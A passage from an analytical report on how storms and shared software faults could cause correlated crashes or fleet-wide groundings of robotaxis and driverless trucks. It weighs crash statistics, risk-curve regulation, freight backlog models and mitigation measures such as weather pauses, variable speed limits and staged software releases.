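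The reductions are smaller in the crashes that most resemble a pileup. Waymo reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes and 59 percent fewer secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision. Teoh and colleagues found 72 percent fewer crashes involving three or more vehicles, although that result is based on nine Waymo crashes.

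In most front-to-rear crashes involving an automated car, another driver hits the automated car. Jang found that in rear-end crashes with an evident injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. The ratio for human drivers was one to one. So automated cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead in ordinary conditions, which suggests that they would seldom add to a pileup if their perception still worked. They are less able to prevent other vehicles from hitting them, which matters if they stop in fog.

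Hardly any of this evidence comes from bad weather, and the main comparisons of Waymo's cars with human drivers, by Waymo itself and by Teoh and colleagues, leave out freeways. Waymo acknowledges that neither its data nor the human benchmark includes much snow. Only two of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened on wet roads, and nobody has published how many miles the cars drove in the wet. Like Tesla's overall crash record, these totals could therefore hide a serious weakness in fog.

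There is less evidence on deaths than on injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes. In September 2025, a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data*, an article on Tucson.com.

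A rough comparison still favours the robotaxis. Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week in March. If 1,000 of its cars drove a million of those miles each week, human drivers covering the same distance would be in about one fatal crash a year. If the robotaxis halved that risk, they would prevent about 0.5 fatal crashes a year. That is far more than the central estimate of 0.03 deaths a year from storm failures, and about equal to the top of the range.

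The balance is less certain for driver assistance. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* put the US traffic death rate at 1.12 per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026. If each of the 1.74 million Tesla subscribers drove 5,000 miles a year with FSD engaged, that rate would imply about 97 deaths a year. FSD would have to reduce those deaths by 2 percent to offset the central estimate of two pileup deaths, and by 41 percent to offset 40. The independent studies of Waymo can't show whether supervised driving achieves either reduction.

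### Should a mass-casualty crash count for more?

Some people judge a technology only by its expected number of deaths. On this view, a death in a hundred-car pileup is no worse than a death at an ordinary intersection, and giving the pileup extra weight leads to more deaths. Suppose an operator can fund only one of two improvements. The first would prevent ten single-death crashes a year, and the second would prevent one 100-death pileup every 20 years. Over 20 years, the first would save 200 lives and the second 100, but an operator that weights each accident by the square of its deaths would choose the second.

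Others argue that a mass-casualty event does harm beyond the deaths. It can overwhelm the nearest hospitals, devastate a small community, and end a programme that was saving lives. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, one involving an Uber test vehicle in 2018 and the other a Cruise robotaxi, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. If a pileup shut down a fleet that was preventing 50 deaths a year, more people could die because of the shutdown than in the pileup.

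Other reasons for caution don't depend on the size of the accident. Estimates are least reliable for rare events, so a low expected number of deaths may only reflect an optimistic guess. The people most at risk may also be in other cars and may never have agreed to share the road with the fleet.

An analyst who counts only expected harm can still include overloaded hospitals and lost trust by estimating the harm from each and adding it to the total. This is better than multiplying the deaths by an arbitrary weight, because others can check each estimate. But neither this method nor evidence about crashes can settle whether losing 100 people together is worse in itself than losing them separately.

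The disagreement has little practical effect for robotaxis on city streets, because even a fleet-wide failure would be unlikely to kill many people in collisions. It matters much more for trucks and driver assistance on freeways.

### Frequency–severity curves

Other industries deal with mass-casualty risk through frequency–severity, or F–N, curves. An F–N curve shows how often per year accidents that kill n or more people happen, usually with logarithmic scales on both axes. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart and require the curve to stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the usual form of the limit, where F(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths:

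F(n) ≤ C / n^α

C sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. When α is 1, the line is risk-neutral, so accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. When α is 2, they must be 100 times rarer. TU Delft explains that public aversion to large accidents has motivated the steeper line.

The Netherlands applies this approach to hazardous industrial sites. Under its guideline, which has an α of 2, accidents that kill ten or more people should happen at most once in 100,000 years at any one site, and accidents that kill 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. Dam regulators use similar charts, according to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*.

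The table uses the driver-assistance scenario to show how much the slope matters. It compares three patterns that each average two deaths a year, assuming for simplicity that every event kills exactly the number shown. The values of C are illustrative. The last pattern would require half of the 2,000 cars to fail, which is plausible only if the same software drove without supervision.

| Pattern | Deaths per event | Events a year | Limit with α = 1, C = 2 | Limit with α = 2, C = 10 |
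|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pileups | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A bad storm every 5 years | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A disastrous storm every 125 years | 250 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.00016 |

All three are equally acceptable under the risk-neutral line. Under the steeper line, separate pileups are barely acceptable, the bad storm is twice as frequent as the limit allows, and the disastrous storm is 50 times as frequent. A regulator that chose an α of 2 would therefore put strong pressure on operators to reduce correlation, even if the average number of deaths stayed the same.

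Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They would instead minimise expected disutility, or average harm. Two made-up fleets, judged against the steeper line from the table, illustrate the problem. The first has 9.9 crashes a year that each kill one person, and a pileup every ten years that kills ten. It stays within the limit, although it kills about 11 people a year. The second fleet's only fatal crash is a pileup that kills 100 people about once every 670 years, an average of 0.15 deaths a year. It exceeds the limit, which allows such a pileup only once in 1,000 years.

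Giving large accidents extra weight doesn't justify that verdict. Even if an analyst squares the number of deaths in each accident, the fleet that passes does more harm, scoring about 20 a year against 15 for the fleet that fails. The verdict is wrong because the limit applies to each point on the curve separately, so a fleet can fail at one point however safe it is everywhere else.

A regulator would also have to decide what counts as one accident and what counts as one fleet. Ten pileups in one storm might count as ten accidents if they happened on different roads, or as one if a single software fault caused them all. If each of ten operators had its own limit, all ten could meet it while their combined risk was ten times the limit. A single fault could also affect all ten fleets in the same storm if they bought their perception software from one supplier.

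## What would a fleet-wide stop do to freight and supply chains?

If every driverless truck in the United States had stopped in late 2026, it would have affected hardly any shops or factories, because there were so few of these trucks. The effect would be much greater if driverless trucks carried half the freight on a busy corridor. It would also depend on why they stopped.

A pileup can close a freeway, usually for hours and sometimes for days. Human drivers also have to wait or take a detour, so the share of vehicles that are automated makes little difference to the delay. A precautionary pause, like Waymo's before the Bay Area storms of late November 2026, takes only the operator's own vehicles off the road, and human drivers may carry on.

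A software fault or a regulator's order can stop a fleet on every route, even in good weather. When Waymo restricted freeway driving in May 2026, it could still offer rides on city streets, but a long-haul trucking company under the same restriction would have almost no business left.

### How far driverless trucking has got

Aurora appears to have the largest driverless operation on US highways. Its trucks run between Dallas and Houston, Dallas and Laredo, Fort Worth and El Paso, Fort Worth and Phoenix, and El Paso and Phoenix. Aurora seems to count each direction as a separate route, for a total of ten. According to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026), nobody sits behind the wheel, but an employee who provides roadside assistance may ride in the rear seat on some trips.

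Aurora expected to have 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of 2026, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. That looks optimistic, since it had just over 20 new trucks in late October. Even if it added 80 in December at the planned 20 a week, it would have needed nearly 100 more in November. Supply delays and quality checks had already slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026).

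Kodiak's trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without their safety observers taking control, but the observers were still on board in September, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). The company planned to remove them by the end of the year. Kodiak AI (2026) put the readiness of its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are safe enough, at 93 percent in September. Its "autonomy readiness measure" was 99 percent by November, according to Benzinga's *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. These figures measure Kodiak's progress through its own checklist, not how safe its trucks are.

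Bot Auto, a smaller developer, has carried a commercial load on a public highway with nobody in the truck, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto names Brett Suma as president and COO*. Volvo and the software company Waabi began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in October, according to WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026). The article calls the trucks autonomous, but someone may still be in the cab. Aurora, Kodiak and Waabi therefore all use the same corridor, and one ice storm could stop all three even if their software had nothing in common.

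The United States has roughly three million heavy trucks, so even 200 driverless ones would be less than 0.01 percent of the total. But Aurora has said it expects to have 30,000 trucks by 2030, and Kodiak is aiming for 5,000 by 2029. Developers have missed many such targets before.

### What weather the trucks can handle

Bad weather constrained Aurora's driverless operations in Texas roughly 40 percent of the time in 2025, according to Aurora (2026). That figure could include late departures as well as cancelled trips, but human truckers in Texas don't lose that much time to weather. Aurora cleared its trucks to drive in rain, fog and heavy wind when it released new software in early 2026. It didn't mention snow or ice in the announcement. Both are rare on most of its routes, but two of the routes now begin in Fort Worth, where the 2021 pileup happened on ice.

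In a dust storm, Aurora's trucks slow down and, if necessary, pull over or leave the highway, according to Trucking Dive. Clearing trucks to drive in more kinds of weather helps freight by reducing pauses, but it also puts more trucks on the road in conditions where a shared perception fault would matter most.

A driverless truck that stops on the shoulder has no driver to put out warning triangles. In 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, exempted such trucks from the requirement and let them use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Aurora said it had shown that beacons would probably be at least as safe as triangles. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association and truck safety groups opposed the exemption. Fog is a reason for concern, because the beacons are at the front of a very long vehicle, while a driver on a divided highway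 would put the furthest triangle about 200 feet behind it.

The exemption also exposes competing fleets to the same legal risk. If FMCSA withdrew it, every company relying on it might have to put a person in each truck or stop. An earlier version had to be renewed every three months, according to VnExpress' *Aurora mở rộng tuyến xe tải tự hành đến Texas*.

### What delays and closures cost now

Trucks carried about 73 percent of US domestic freight by weight in 2024, according to the American Trucking Associations, an industry group. Their share of ton-miles is lower because trains carry heavy goods over longer distances. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts truck freight at over 30 million tons a day, consistent with the industry group's figure of about 11 billion tons a year.

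The Federal Highway Administration estimates that weather delays cost trucking companies $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion a year. This figure is well over a decade old, and prices and traffic have risen since. It also leaves out losses to customers, such as a factory that has to stop for lack of parts.

Washington State's transport department estimated some of those losses in a 2008 study. Floods had closed Interstate 5 for four days in December 2007, and snow and avalanches closed Interstate 90 for four days soon afterwards. The department put the combined cost to the state's economy at about $75 million, or roughly $9 million a day in the prices of the time. Both roads are major freight routes with poor alternatives, so a typical closure would cost less.

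Neither estimate can be scaled up to a grounding. During a closure, trucks can often take another road, and the backlog starts to clear when the road reopens. A grounding leaves the roads open but creates a shortage of trucks that can legally use them, or of people to drive them.

### An illustrative corridor

Suppose a 1,000-mile corridor carries 1,000 truckloads a day, and driverless trucks from one operator carry a share s of them. If the fleet stops while human drivers continue, the backlog after T days is:

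B = T · (s·L − R)

L is the number of loads a day, and R is the number of extra loads that human drivers could carry each day with spare trucks and hours. If R is larger than s·L, there is no backlog. Once the fleet returns, the time to clear the backlog is:

t = B / (R + A)

A is the spare capacity of the driverless trucks. We assume both groups can carry 10 percent more than usual, which may be too high for driverless trucks because they already run almost around the clock.

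If the stopped fleet normally carries 2 percent of 1,000 daily loads, human drivers would have to pick up 20 more loads a day. They normally carry the other 980 and, with 10 percent to spare, could take 98 more, so they could cover for the fleet for as long as necessary. At a 50 percent share, they could take only 50 of the fleet's 500 daily loads, and the backlog would grow by 450 a day. With that spare capacity, human drivers can cover for the fleet completely only if its share is below about 9 percent.

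The table applies this to two events, using only invented inputs. In the first, a storm closes the road to everyone for one day, and the operator keeps its fleet parked for two more. In the second, a software fault grounds the fleet for three weeks in good weather. Recovery is the time it takes to clear the backlog, counted from when the road reopens after the storm, or from when the fleet returns after the software fault.

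| Driverless share | Spare human capacity, loads a day | Recovery after the storm | Recovery after the grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10 days | no grounding |
| 2% | 98 | 10 days | none needed |
| 20% | 80 | 14 days | 25 days |
| 50% | 50 | 21 days | 95 days |
| 50%, with drivers in reserve | 300 | 6 days | 12 days |

The two extra days of caution add less than half a day to the recovery at a 2 percent share, but more than double it at 50 percent. In the last row, where carriers have kept enough drivers and trucks for 300 extra loads a day, the corridor recovers faster than it would with human drivers alone. Losing that reserve delays recovery more than doubling the length of the storm does. With the reserve, the corridor would recover from a two-day closure in about nine days, but without it, recovery from a one-day closure takes 21 days.

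Recovery would take less than 95 days because shippers would switch to rail, pay drivers to come from other regions, or cancel orders. These options work better if only one corridor is affected. If a grounding stopped trucks running the same software across the country, shippers on every corridor would be bidding for the same drivers.

Dispatchers could also decide which loads go first. At a 50 percent share, human drivers could still move 550 loads a day, so food, medicine and urgent factory parts could arrive on time if they made up less than half the freight. Other goods would wait longer than the average suggests. Prioritizing loads would be harder on a route such as Dallas–Laredo, which carries fresh fruit that can't wait three weeks. Hirschbach, a large carrier, has hauled berries on that route in supervised trials with Aurora. Laredo handles about 40 percent of freight between the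 United States and Mexico, according to Aurora.

### Why the spare drivers may disappear

Federal rules limit truckers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window, followed by a 10-hour break, according to TribLive. A driverless truck needs no breaks. In Aurora's own comparison, reported by VnExpress, a human driver completes three trips a week on the Fort Worth–Phoenix route and a driverless truck eight.

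At those rates, about 440 driverless trucks could carry the 500 daily loads in the example, but the same work would take nearly 1,170 human drivers. Putting a driver in each grounded truck wouldn't solve the problem, even if all the trucks still had usable controls, because 440 trucks with one driver each would carry only about 190 loads a day. Teams of two could carry more but would need twice as many drivers.

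By the same arithmetic, one corridor could become dependent on driverless trucks long before the country as a whole did. Aurora's planned 200 trucks could carry about 230 loads a day on this route, nearly a quarter of the total in the example.

Carriers have little reason to pay for drivers they rarely need, and the reserve of 300 loads a day would require about 700 drivers and their trucks. Brett Suma, Bot Auto's president, told FreightWaves that a company with one load, an autonomous truck and a driver who has worked there for 12 years will give the load to the driver and leave an expensive truck idle. Suma regards this as a reason to build a network around autonomous trucks from the start, and he sees a great benefit in not having to worry about a supply of drivers. That helps on most days, but it leaves the network with no drivers of its own to call on in a grounding.

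Value Truck is among the carriers taking a less drastic approach. It plans to use Aurora's trucks between Dallas and Laredo and between Fort Worth and Phoenix, and to move its own drivers to local freight. Those drivers would keep their licences and could return to long-haul work in an emergency, although local deliveries would then suffer. The reserve of drivers would shrink more slowly this way, but it would still shrink if the company didn't replace retiring drivers.

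### Human truckers stop too

Human truckers also stop in severe storms, and police close roads to everyone, so only the additional stops and the extra hours added to other stops should count against automation. In the corridor example, the first day of the storm leaves 1,000 loads waiting whatever the driverless share is. At a 50 percent share, the operator's two days of extra caution add 900 more loads.

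Driverless trucks may help freight recover after a storm. A human driver's 14-hour driving window usually keeps running while the truck is stuck in traffic. Regulators allow up to two more hours in unexpected bad weather, but many drivers would still have to take their 10-hour break soon after the road reopened. A driverless truck could leave at once. If an operator stopped its trucks in the same weather that would stop careful human drivers, its fleet would add little to the delay and might shorten it.

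This reply works well for storms but not for groundings, because human drivers have no equivalent of a software fault that stops all of them for three weeks. Even for storms, it depends on how often operators pause while other trucks are still moving. Judging by Aurora's 40 percent figure, this probably happened often in 2025. The wider weather approval should have made it less common since then, but the size of the reduction is unknown unless Aurora publishes a new figure.

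### A comparison with the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in five months killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Every MAX had that software, so regulators couldn't limit the grounding to a few faulty aircraft. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

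Southwest Airlines had 34 of the planes in a fleet of about 750, or less than 5 percent. Yet the grounding cut its 2019 operating income by an estimated $828 million, by the airline's own calculation, partly because it had planned its schedule around dozens more that Boeing then couldn't deliver. Grounding a small share of a fleet can therefore be expensive when a company has little spare capacity and has already planned on growth. Hirschbach and Charger Logistics, which have each agreed to take 500 Aurora trucks, could be in a similar position if a grounding came just as the trucks were due.

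The comparison fails because airlines and trucking companies have different reserves. Southwest was short of planes, but it still had its pilots, who could fly its older 737s. A carrier that had replaced its drivers would be short of drivers instead, and hiring and training people can take longer than leasing a truck. But trucking has many thousands of small companies that can take on extra loads at short notice, while an airline can't easily find another airline with empty planes.

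A truck grounding would probably also be shorter. Boeing had to redesign the software and win approval for both it and new pilot training, whereas Waymo returned to freeways within weeks of its May restriction. But that fix didn't last, and California's November freeway ban has no end date. A regulator that had seen one quick fix fail might keep trucks off the road much longer the second time.

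## Which measures keep one failure from becoming many?

Parking a whole fleet during a storm prevents its vehicles from driving into a pileup, but it costs money and can delay freight. Other measures let vehicles keep driving and make one failure less likely to spread to the rest. Almost all of these remove one shared cause of failure but add another, such as a forecast or mobile network that every vehicle depends on.

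### Staying out of the storm

Weather limits in the ODD, fleet pauses and map exclusions (which close roads such as flood-prone underpasses to the fleet) keep vehicles away from the hazard. They work even if engineers don't know why the vehicles fail in bad weather, because no vehicle has to perceive its surroundings in those conditions.

The main drawback of pausing a fleet is lost service. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 3,000 vehicles provided over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, or about 19 a day each. At that rate, pausing 1,000 cars for a day would cancel roughly 19,000 rides. Some of those passengers would drive themselves through the storm, and any crashes they had would not appear in the operator's record. A pause can also last much longer than a storm. Waymo's San Antonio service stopped in late April after a flood swept away one empty car, and it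 was still closed about a month later, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026).

Relying on a forecast to decide when cars should stop driving adds a new common cause of failure, because one missed storm leaves the whole fleet on the road. In Atlanta on May 20, 2026, more than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour. Waymo said streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Waymo also uses other inputs, but a car got stuck before any of the company's internal triggers took effect (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

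An operator could pause earlier, but this would cause more false alarms. If C is the cost of a pause and L is the harm it would prevent in a real flood, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above C/L. If L is 50 times C, the operator should pause at any chance above 2 percent. At a 2 percent chance, 49 out of 50 pauses would be unnecessary, which the operator might find hard to explain to customers.

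Map exclusions disrupt service less than a pause does, but they protect vehicles only from hazards the operator has thought of. They also concentrate the fleet on the remaining roads. If an operator closes one of three equally busy parallel roads to its vehicles, each of the other two carries 50 percent more of them, so flooding from a blocked drain on either road would affect more vehicles.

### Waymo's account of its weather programme

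In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo describes how it prepares its cars for winter, but gives no failure rates. Waymo claims that its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that its cars adjust their speed, acceleration and braking when they detect low traction. Heating elements and a cleaning system keep the sensors clear. Engineers test the cars on ice at closed tracks and simulate rare events, such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Waymo also sets guidelines for when its cars will operate in each place, but doesn't give the thresholds.

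By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow. Four months later it reported driving over 4 million miles a week, a rate at which its fleet covers the same distance in about four hours at most. Waymo gained more experience the following winter, when it tested in cities including New York, Detroit, Denver and Philadelphia (Hunt, 2026). In Philadelphia, the cars still had a person on board.

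Each car acts as a mobile weather station and shares its data with the rest of the fleet in the city, which may be the most useful part of the programme for limiting correlated failures. If the first car detects a fog bank, later cars can slow down before they reach it. But the first car has to recognise the fog, and if the whole fleet has the same weakness in degradation detection, there may be no warning. Sharing also spreads mistakes, so a car that classifies steam from a manhole as fog could slow every Waymo in the neighbourhood.

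### Slowing down in time

A vehicle that measures visibility can drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. This is safer than using one fixed speed for all fog, but an error in the visibility estimate can become a common cause of failure across a fleet. Suppose every car estimates visibility at 75 metres when it is really 50. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 4 m/s², the cars would drive at about 81 km/h instead of 65. Any car that came upon a stopped truck would hit it at about 51 km/h (32 mph). A roadside sensor can provide a second estimate, and the car can use the lower of the two.

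Warnings from vehicles ahead can reach a car long before its own sensors detect a hazard, but they must arrive early enough for it to slow down. Slowing from 65 to 30 mph on ice, with braking at 1 m/s², takes about 330 metres, and a five-second network delay adds another 145 metres. Direct radio links between vehicles avoid the network and its failures, but only vehicles with compatible equipment can receive the messages, and warnings shared only within one fleet don't reach human drivers behind.

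Variable speed limits apply to both automated vehicles and human drivers. Electronic signs lower the limit as visibility falls, so an automated vehicle that slows down is less likely to become an obstacle to faster drivers. A well-studied system covers the foggy 12-mile stretch of Interstate 77 in Virginia where drivers had been going too fast for the visibility. Its limit can fall from 65 mph to 30 mph, according to SSTI's *Variable speed limits effective along Virginia’s foggy highways* (2019), an article from a US transport-policy group. The limit drops by at most 15 mph every five minutes, so it takes at least ten minutes to go from the first reduction to the lowest limit. This protects drivers from sudden changes, but a fog bank can form in less than ten minutes.

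The system sets the speed limit from measured visibility and traffic speed, according to Roads & Bridges' *Through the gloaming*. Signs like these also expose competing fleets and human drivers to the same errors. If a visibility sensor fails in severe weather and the sign stays at 65 mph, all of them see a limit that is too high.

### Do these warnings prevent crashes?

The Virginia results are promising but weak. *Impacts of the I-77 Variable Speed Limit System* (2018) compared speeds and crashes before and after the system started in October 2016. When visibility was between 250 and 645 feet, average speeds fell by 2 to 5 mph, and the crash rate in low visibility fell by more than half, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Variable Speed Limits (VSL) cut crash rates by more than half* (2018). Drivers still exceeded the posted limits, and the researchers had no speed data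 for when visibility was below 250 feet. Speeds also changed less on the approach to the fog, where drivers most need to slow down.

Only two fog-related crashes happened after the system started, which is too few for a firm conclusion. If the average without it were five crashes, chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in eight. Later analysis of Virginia's crash data was also inconclusive.

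Studies elsewhere used a stronger method called empirical Bayes. Authorities often install warning signs after a few unusually bad years, and crashes would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. The method corrects for this by using data from similar roads to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the signs. *Evaluating Safety Effects of Variable Speed Limit System* (Pu et al., 2017) applied it to 9,787 crashes over six years on Interstate 5 in Washington State and found 29 percent fewer crashes with variable speed limits, with a standard deviation of 5 percent. That figure covers crashes in all weather, so the effect in fog could be larger or smaller.

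Evidence from British Columbia is more relevant to storms. *BCMoTI Road Weather Information System and Variable Message Sign Integration* evaluated six places on rural undivided highways where weather stations feed electronic message signs. The study, again using the empirical Bayes method, found that winter crashes that killed or injured someone fell by 32.7 percent.

Warnings inside the car may work less well in heavy traffic, when a pileup can grow fastest. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS and Extreme Weather Events* (2024) summarises a Florida simulation in which drivers received fog warnings by sound and on a head-up display. The risk of a rear-end crash fell by 48.7 percent in light traffic but by only 6.6 percent in heavy traffic, probably because drivers who follow closely have little room to respond to a warning.

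Some warning systems may not help. In a blog analysis, Downey (2012) compared crash rates in directions of travel with and without a warning system. In the directions with the system, the rate had been falling but rose sharply in 1997, just after the system started, while the rate in the other directions stayed flat. Rates had been unusually low shortly before the system started, so some of the increase may have been a return to normal.

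Virginia's system cost $7.5 million, or about $625,000 a mile, so signs like these make sense mainly where fog is frequent. None of these studies measured automated vehicles. Those vehicles could follow a lowered speed limit exactly, which many of Virginia's drivers did not do.

### Where a vehicle can stop

A vehicle that can't continue should leave the traffic lane before it stops. Aurora (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that if a truck's request for help went unanswered, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The truck then doesn't depend on remote staff or the network, but it does need somewhere to go, and the toll lanes in the Fort Worth pileup had concrete barriers on both sides. An operator can map safe stopping places in advance and have its vehicles leave at the last exit before a stretch without any.

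Stopping places can fill up, however. A lay-by 100 metres long has room for about four tractor-trailers. If twenty trucks follow the same rule and head for it in the same fog, about sixteen won't fit, and they may block a shoulder that ambulances need. The operator could spread the trucks out by assigning each one a stopping place before the bad weather arrives.

Waymo told the senator about a tool for cars that stop in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Covering 15 metres at that speed takes 17 seconds, which may be too slow in fog but is much better than waiting for a tow truck. The tool needs a working connection, which a storm may cut, and as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

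### Stopping the rest of the fleet

After the first failure, the operator has to keep other vehicles away from the location. If a vehicle arrives every 3 minutes and the operator takes 30 minutes to react, about ten more vehicles enter the hazard. If a denser fleet has a vehicle arriving every 20 seconds, 90 would enter in the same time. To limit the number to two, the operator would have to react within six minutes in the first case and within 40 seconds in the second. Adding cars can therefore make an operator less safe if its reaction time stays the same.

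Part of the delay comes from waiting for enough evidence. Suppose the operator acts after k similar failures, and each arriving vehicle has a chance q of failing in a way that the operator detects. If h is the time between arrivals and d is the time it takes to redirect the fleet, the expected number of vehicles that enter after the first failure is:

n = (k − 1) / q + d / h

With k = 3, q = 0.5, d = 6 minutes and h = 3 minutes, six more vehicles enter. If the operator acts on the first report, only two more enter, but any false report then diverts the fleet. If the vehicles detect only a tenth of their own failures (q = 0.1), 22 more enter. Faster communication would hardly help in that case, because nearly all the delay comes from unnoticed failures.

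Waymo's new alert for sudden increases in similar requests should shorten the delay, which was about 55 minutes in the San Francisco power cut. Waymo also has incident managers on duty around the clock, according to its filing. But if a person has to approve each stop, the response may take minutes, which is too long for a dense fleet.

An automatic stop would be faster, but a faulty alert or a forged message could then halt every vehicle in a city. It would be safer to let the automatic system divert vehicles approaching the hazard and have people decide whether to halt the whole fleet. Diversion doesn't help a vehicle that is already stuck. At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. on the day of the power cut, the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area around a fire. At 5:43, a dispatcher still had to call Waymo to remove a car that was blocking a street, according to SFMTA.

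A fleet that leaves the road also needs somewhere to park. Waymo told its cars to pull over that evening so it could bring them back to its depots in waves, but some of its facilities had lost power too. Even if the depots are working and can together take in five cars a minute, 800 cars need two hours and 40 minutes to return.

### When every vehicle asks for help at once

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for its 3,000 vehicles. It said staff usually answer in seconds. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, none of the seven companies it covers would disclose how often staff intervene, so any staffing calculation has to assume a request rate.

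Suppose 800 cars are in a storm. After each answer, a car drives for an average of 10 minutes before it needs help again. Each answer takes 2 minutes, because the scenes are hard to interpret. Of the 70 staff, 50 are free to help these cars, while the rest serve other cities. When all the staff are busy, the average wait is:

W = N·s / c − a − s

N is the number of cars, s the time per answer, c the number of staff, and a the driving time between requests. The wait here is 32 − 10 − 2 = 20 minutes. To answer nearly every request immediately, the operator would need more than 133 staff. On a quiet day, when each car sends one request an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds, the same 800 cars would keep about seven people busy.

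| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes |
| Cars drive 20 minutes between requests | 10 minutes |
| Each answer takes 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 100 staff instead of 50 | 4 minutes |
| 400 cars instead of 800 | 4 minutes |

Taking half the cars off the road early shortens the wait for an answer as much as doubling the staff, without adding 50 people who would be idle on most days. Answering faster also helps a lot. If staff could mark a whole flooded district at once, as Waymo's staff can now do for power cuts, they wouldn't have to answer many cars separately, but one mistake could mislead every car.

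Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, so real waits could be shorter than in the example. They could be longer for difficult requests, which only a specialised team in the United States can handle. Waymo's remote staff work at four sites in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and if one site fails, the others take over its work. This protects the fleet from a local power cut, but it also means a storm in one city can lengthen the wait in another.

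### Releasing software in stages

An operator can install new software on a few vehicles first and watch for problems before updating the rest. This keeps a new fault from reaching the whole fleet at once, provided the fault appears during the trial. If a fault shows up in one heavy-snow trip in 1,000, the trial needs about 3,000 such trips for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Two hundred cars each making 15 trips a day could complete those in one day of heavy snow, but a trial between May and October might include no snow at all. The trial should therefore last until the cars have driven in the severe weather they are expected to handle, or the operator should keep cars with the new software out of that weather.

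A Waymo fault with school buses shows how a trial can miss a problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software release dated August 20, 2025, that changed how Waymo's cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on too early, because the software calculated that they were in the bus's way. Waymo had installed the release broadly by mid-September, and the first known case came on September 22. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and November 17. Police issued 12 citations, the last on November 14, and no collisions occurred.

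So staging slows good changes as well as bad ones. The table shows how long Waymo took to change every affected vehicle in five recalls, including one for a software and map update (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, 2024) and one for collisions with gates and chains (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025).

| Change | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Software and map update | May 29 to June 6, 2024 | 8 days |
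| Software for gates and chains | November 7 to December 26, 2024 | 7 weeks |
| Software for school buses | November 5 to 17, 2025 | 12 days |
| Weather limits and map changes for floods | April 20, 2026 | Same day |
| Software for freeway construction zones | June 16 to 29, 2026 | 13 days |

The flood limits restricted where and when the cars could drive, and they were the only change that reached every vehicle within a day. Restrictions are less likely to cause a new crash than new driving software, so it makes sense to apply them everywhere at once and test the software more slowly. A restriction can still go wrong, for example if a mistaken map change closes the only route to a depot.

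Waymo could restrict 3,791 vehicles in a day because it owns them all and they take instructions from the same source. Nobody could change the habits of that many human drivers so quickly. But shared software also means an operator can introduce the same fault into every vehicle within a day. An operator can reduce this risk and keep much of the benefit by applying restrictions quickly and lifting them slowly.

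### Using different sensors and models

Combining different types of sensor protects a vehicle from weather that defeats only one type. The combination costs more, uses more power and needs more calibration and cleaning than a single type. It can also introduce a shared weak point. If one tank of washer fluid serves the cameras, lidar and radar, and the fluid freezes, slush can cover all three.

The experiments with research models suggest that a second perception model in the same vehicle would often miss the same obstacles as the first. The vehicle also needs a rule for when the models disagree. If it brakes whenever either model detects an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles than with one model but may brake unnecessarily up to twice as often. If it brakes only when both agree, it misses more obstacles than either model would alone. A fault in the software that applies the rule can also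 defeat both models.

An operator could instead run different models in different vehicles. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 vehicles uses one model, and all of them fail in one storm in 100. If half the fleet switches to a second model that is equally reliable but fails in different storms, 500 vehicles fail in each of two storms in 100. The average number of failures stays the same, but the average number of pairs of vehicles that fail together falls by half, and so does the extra harm from clustering.

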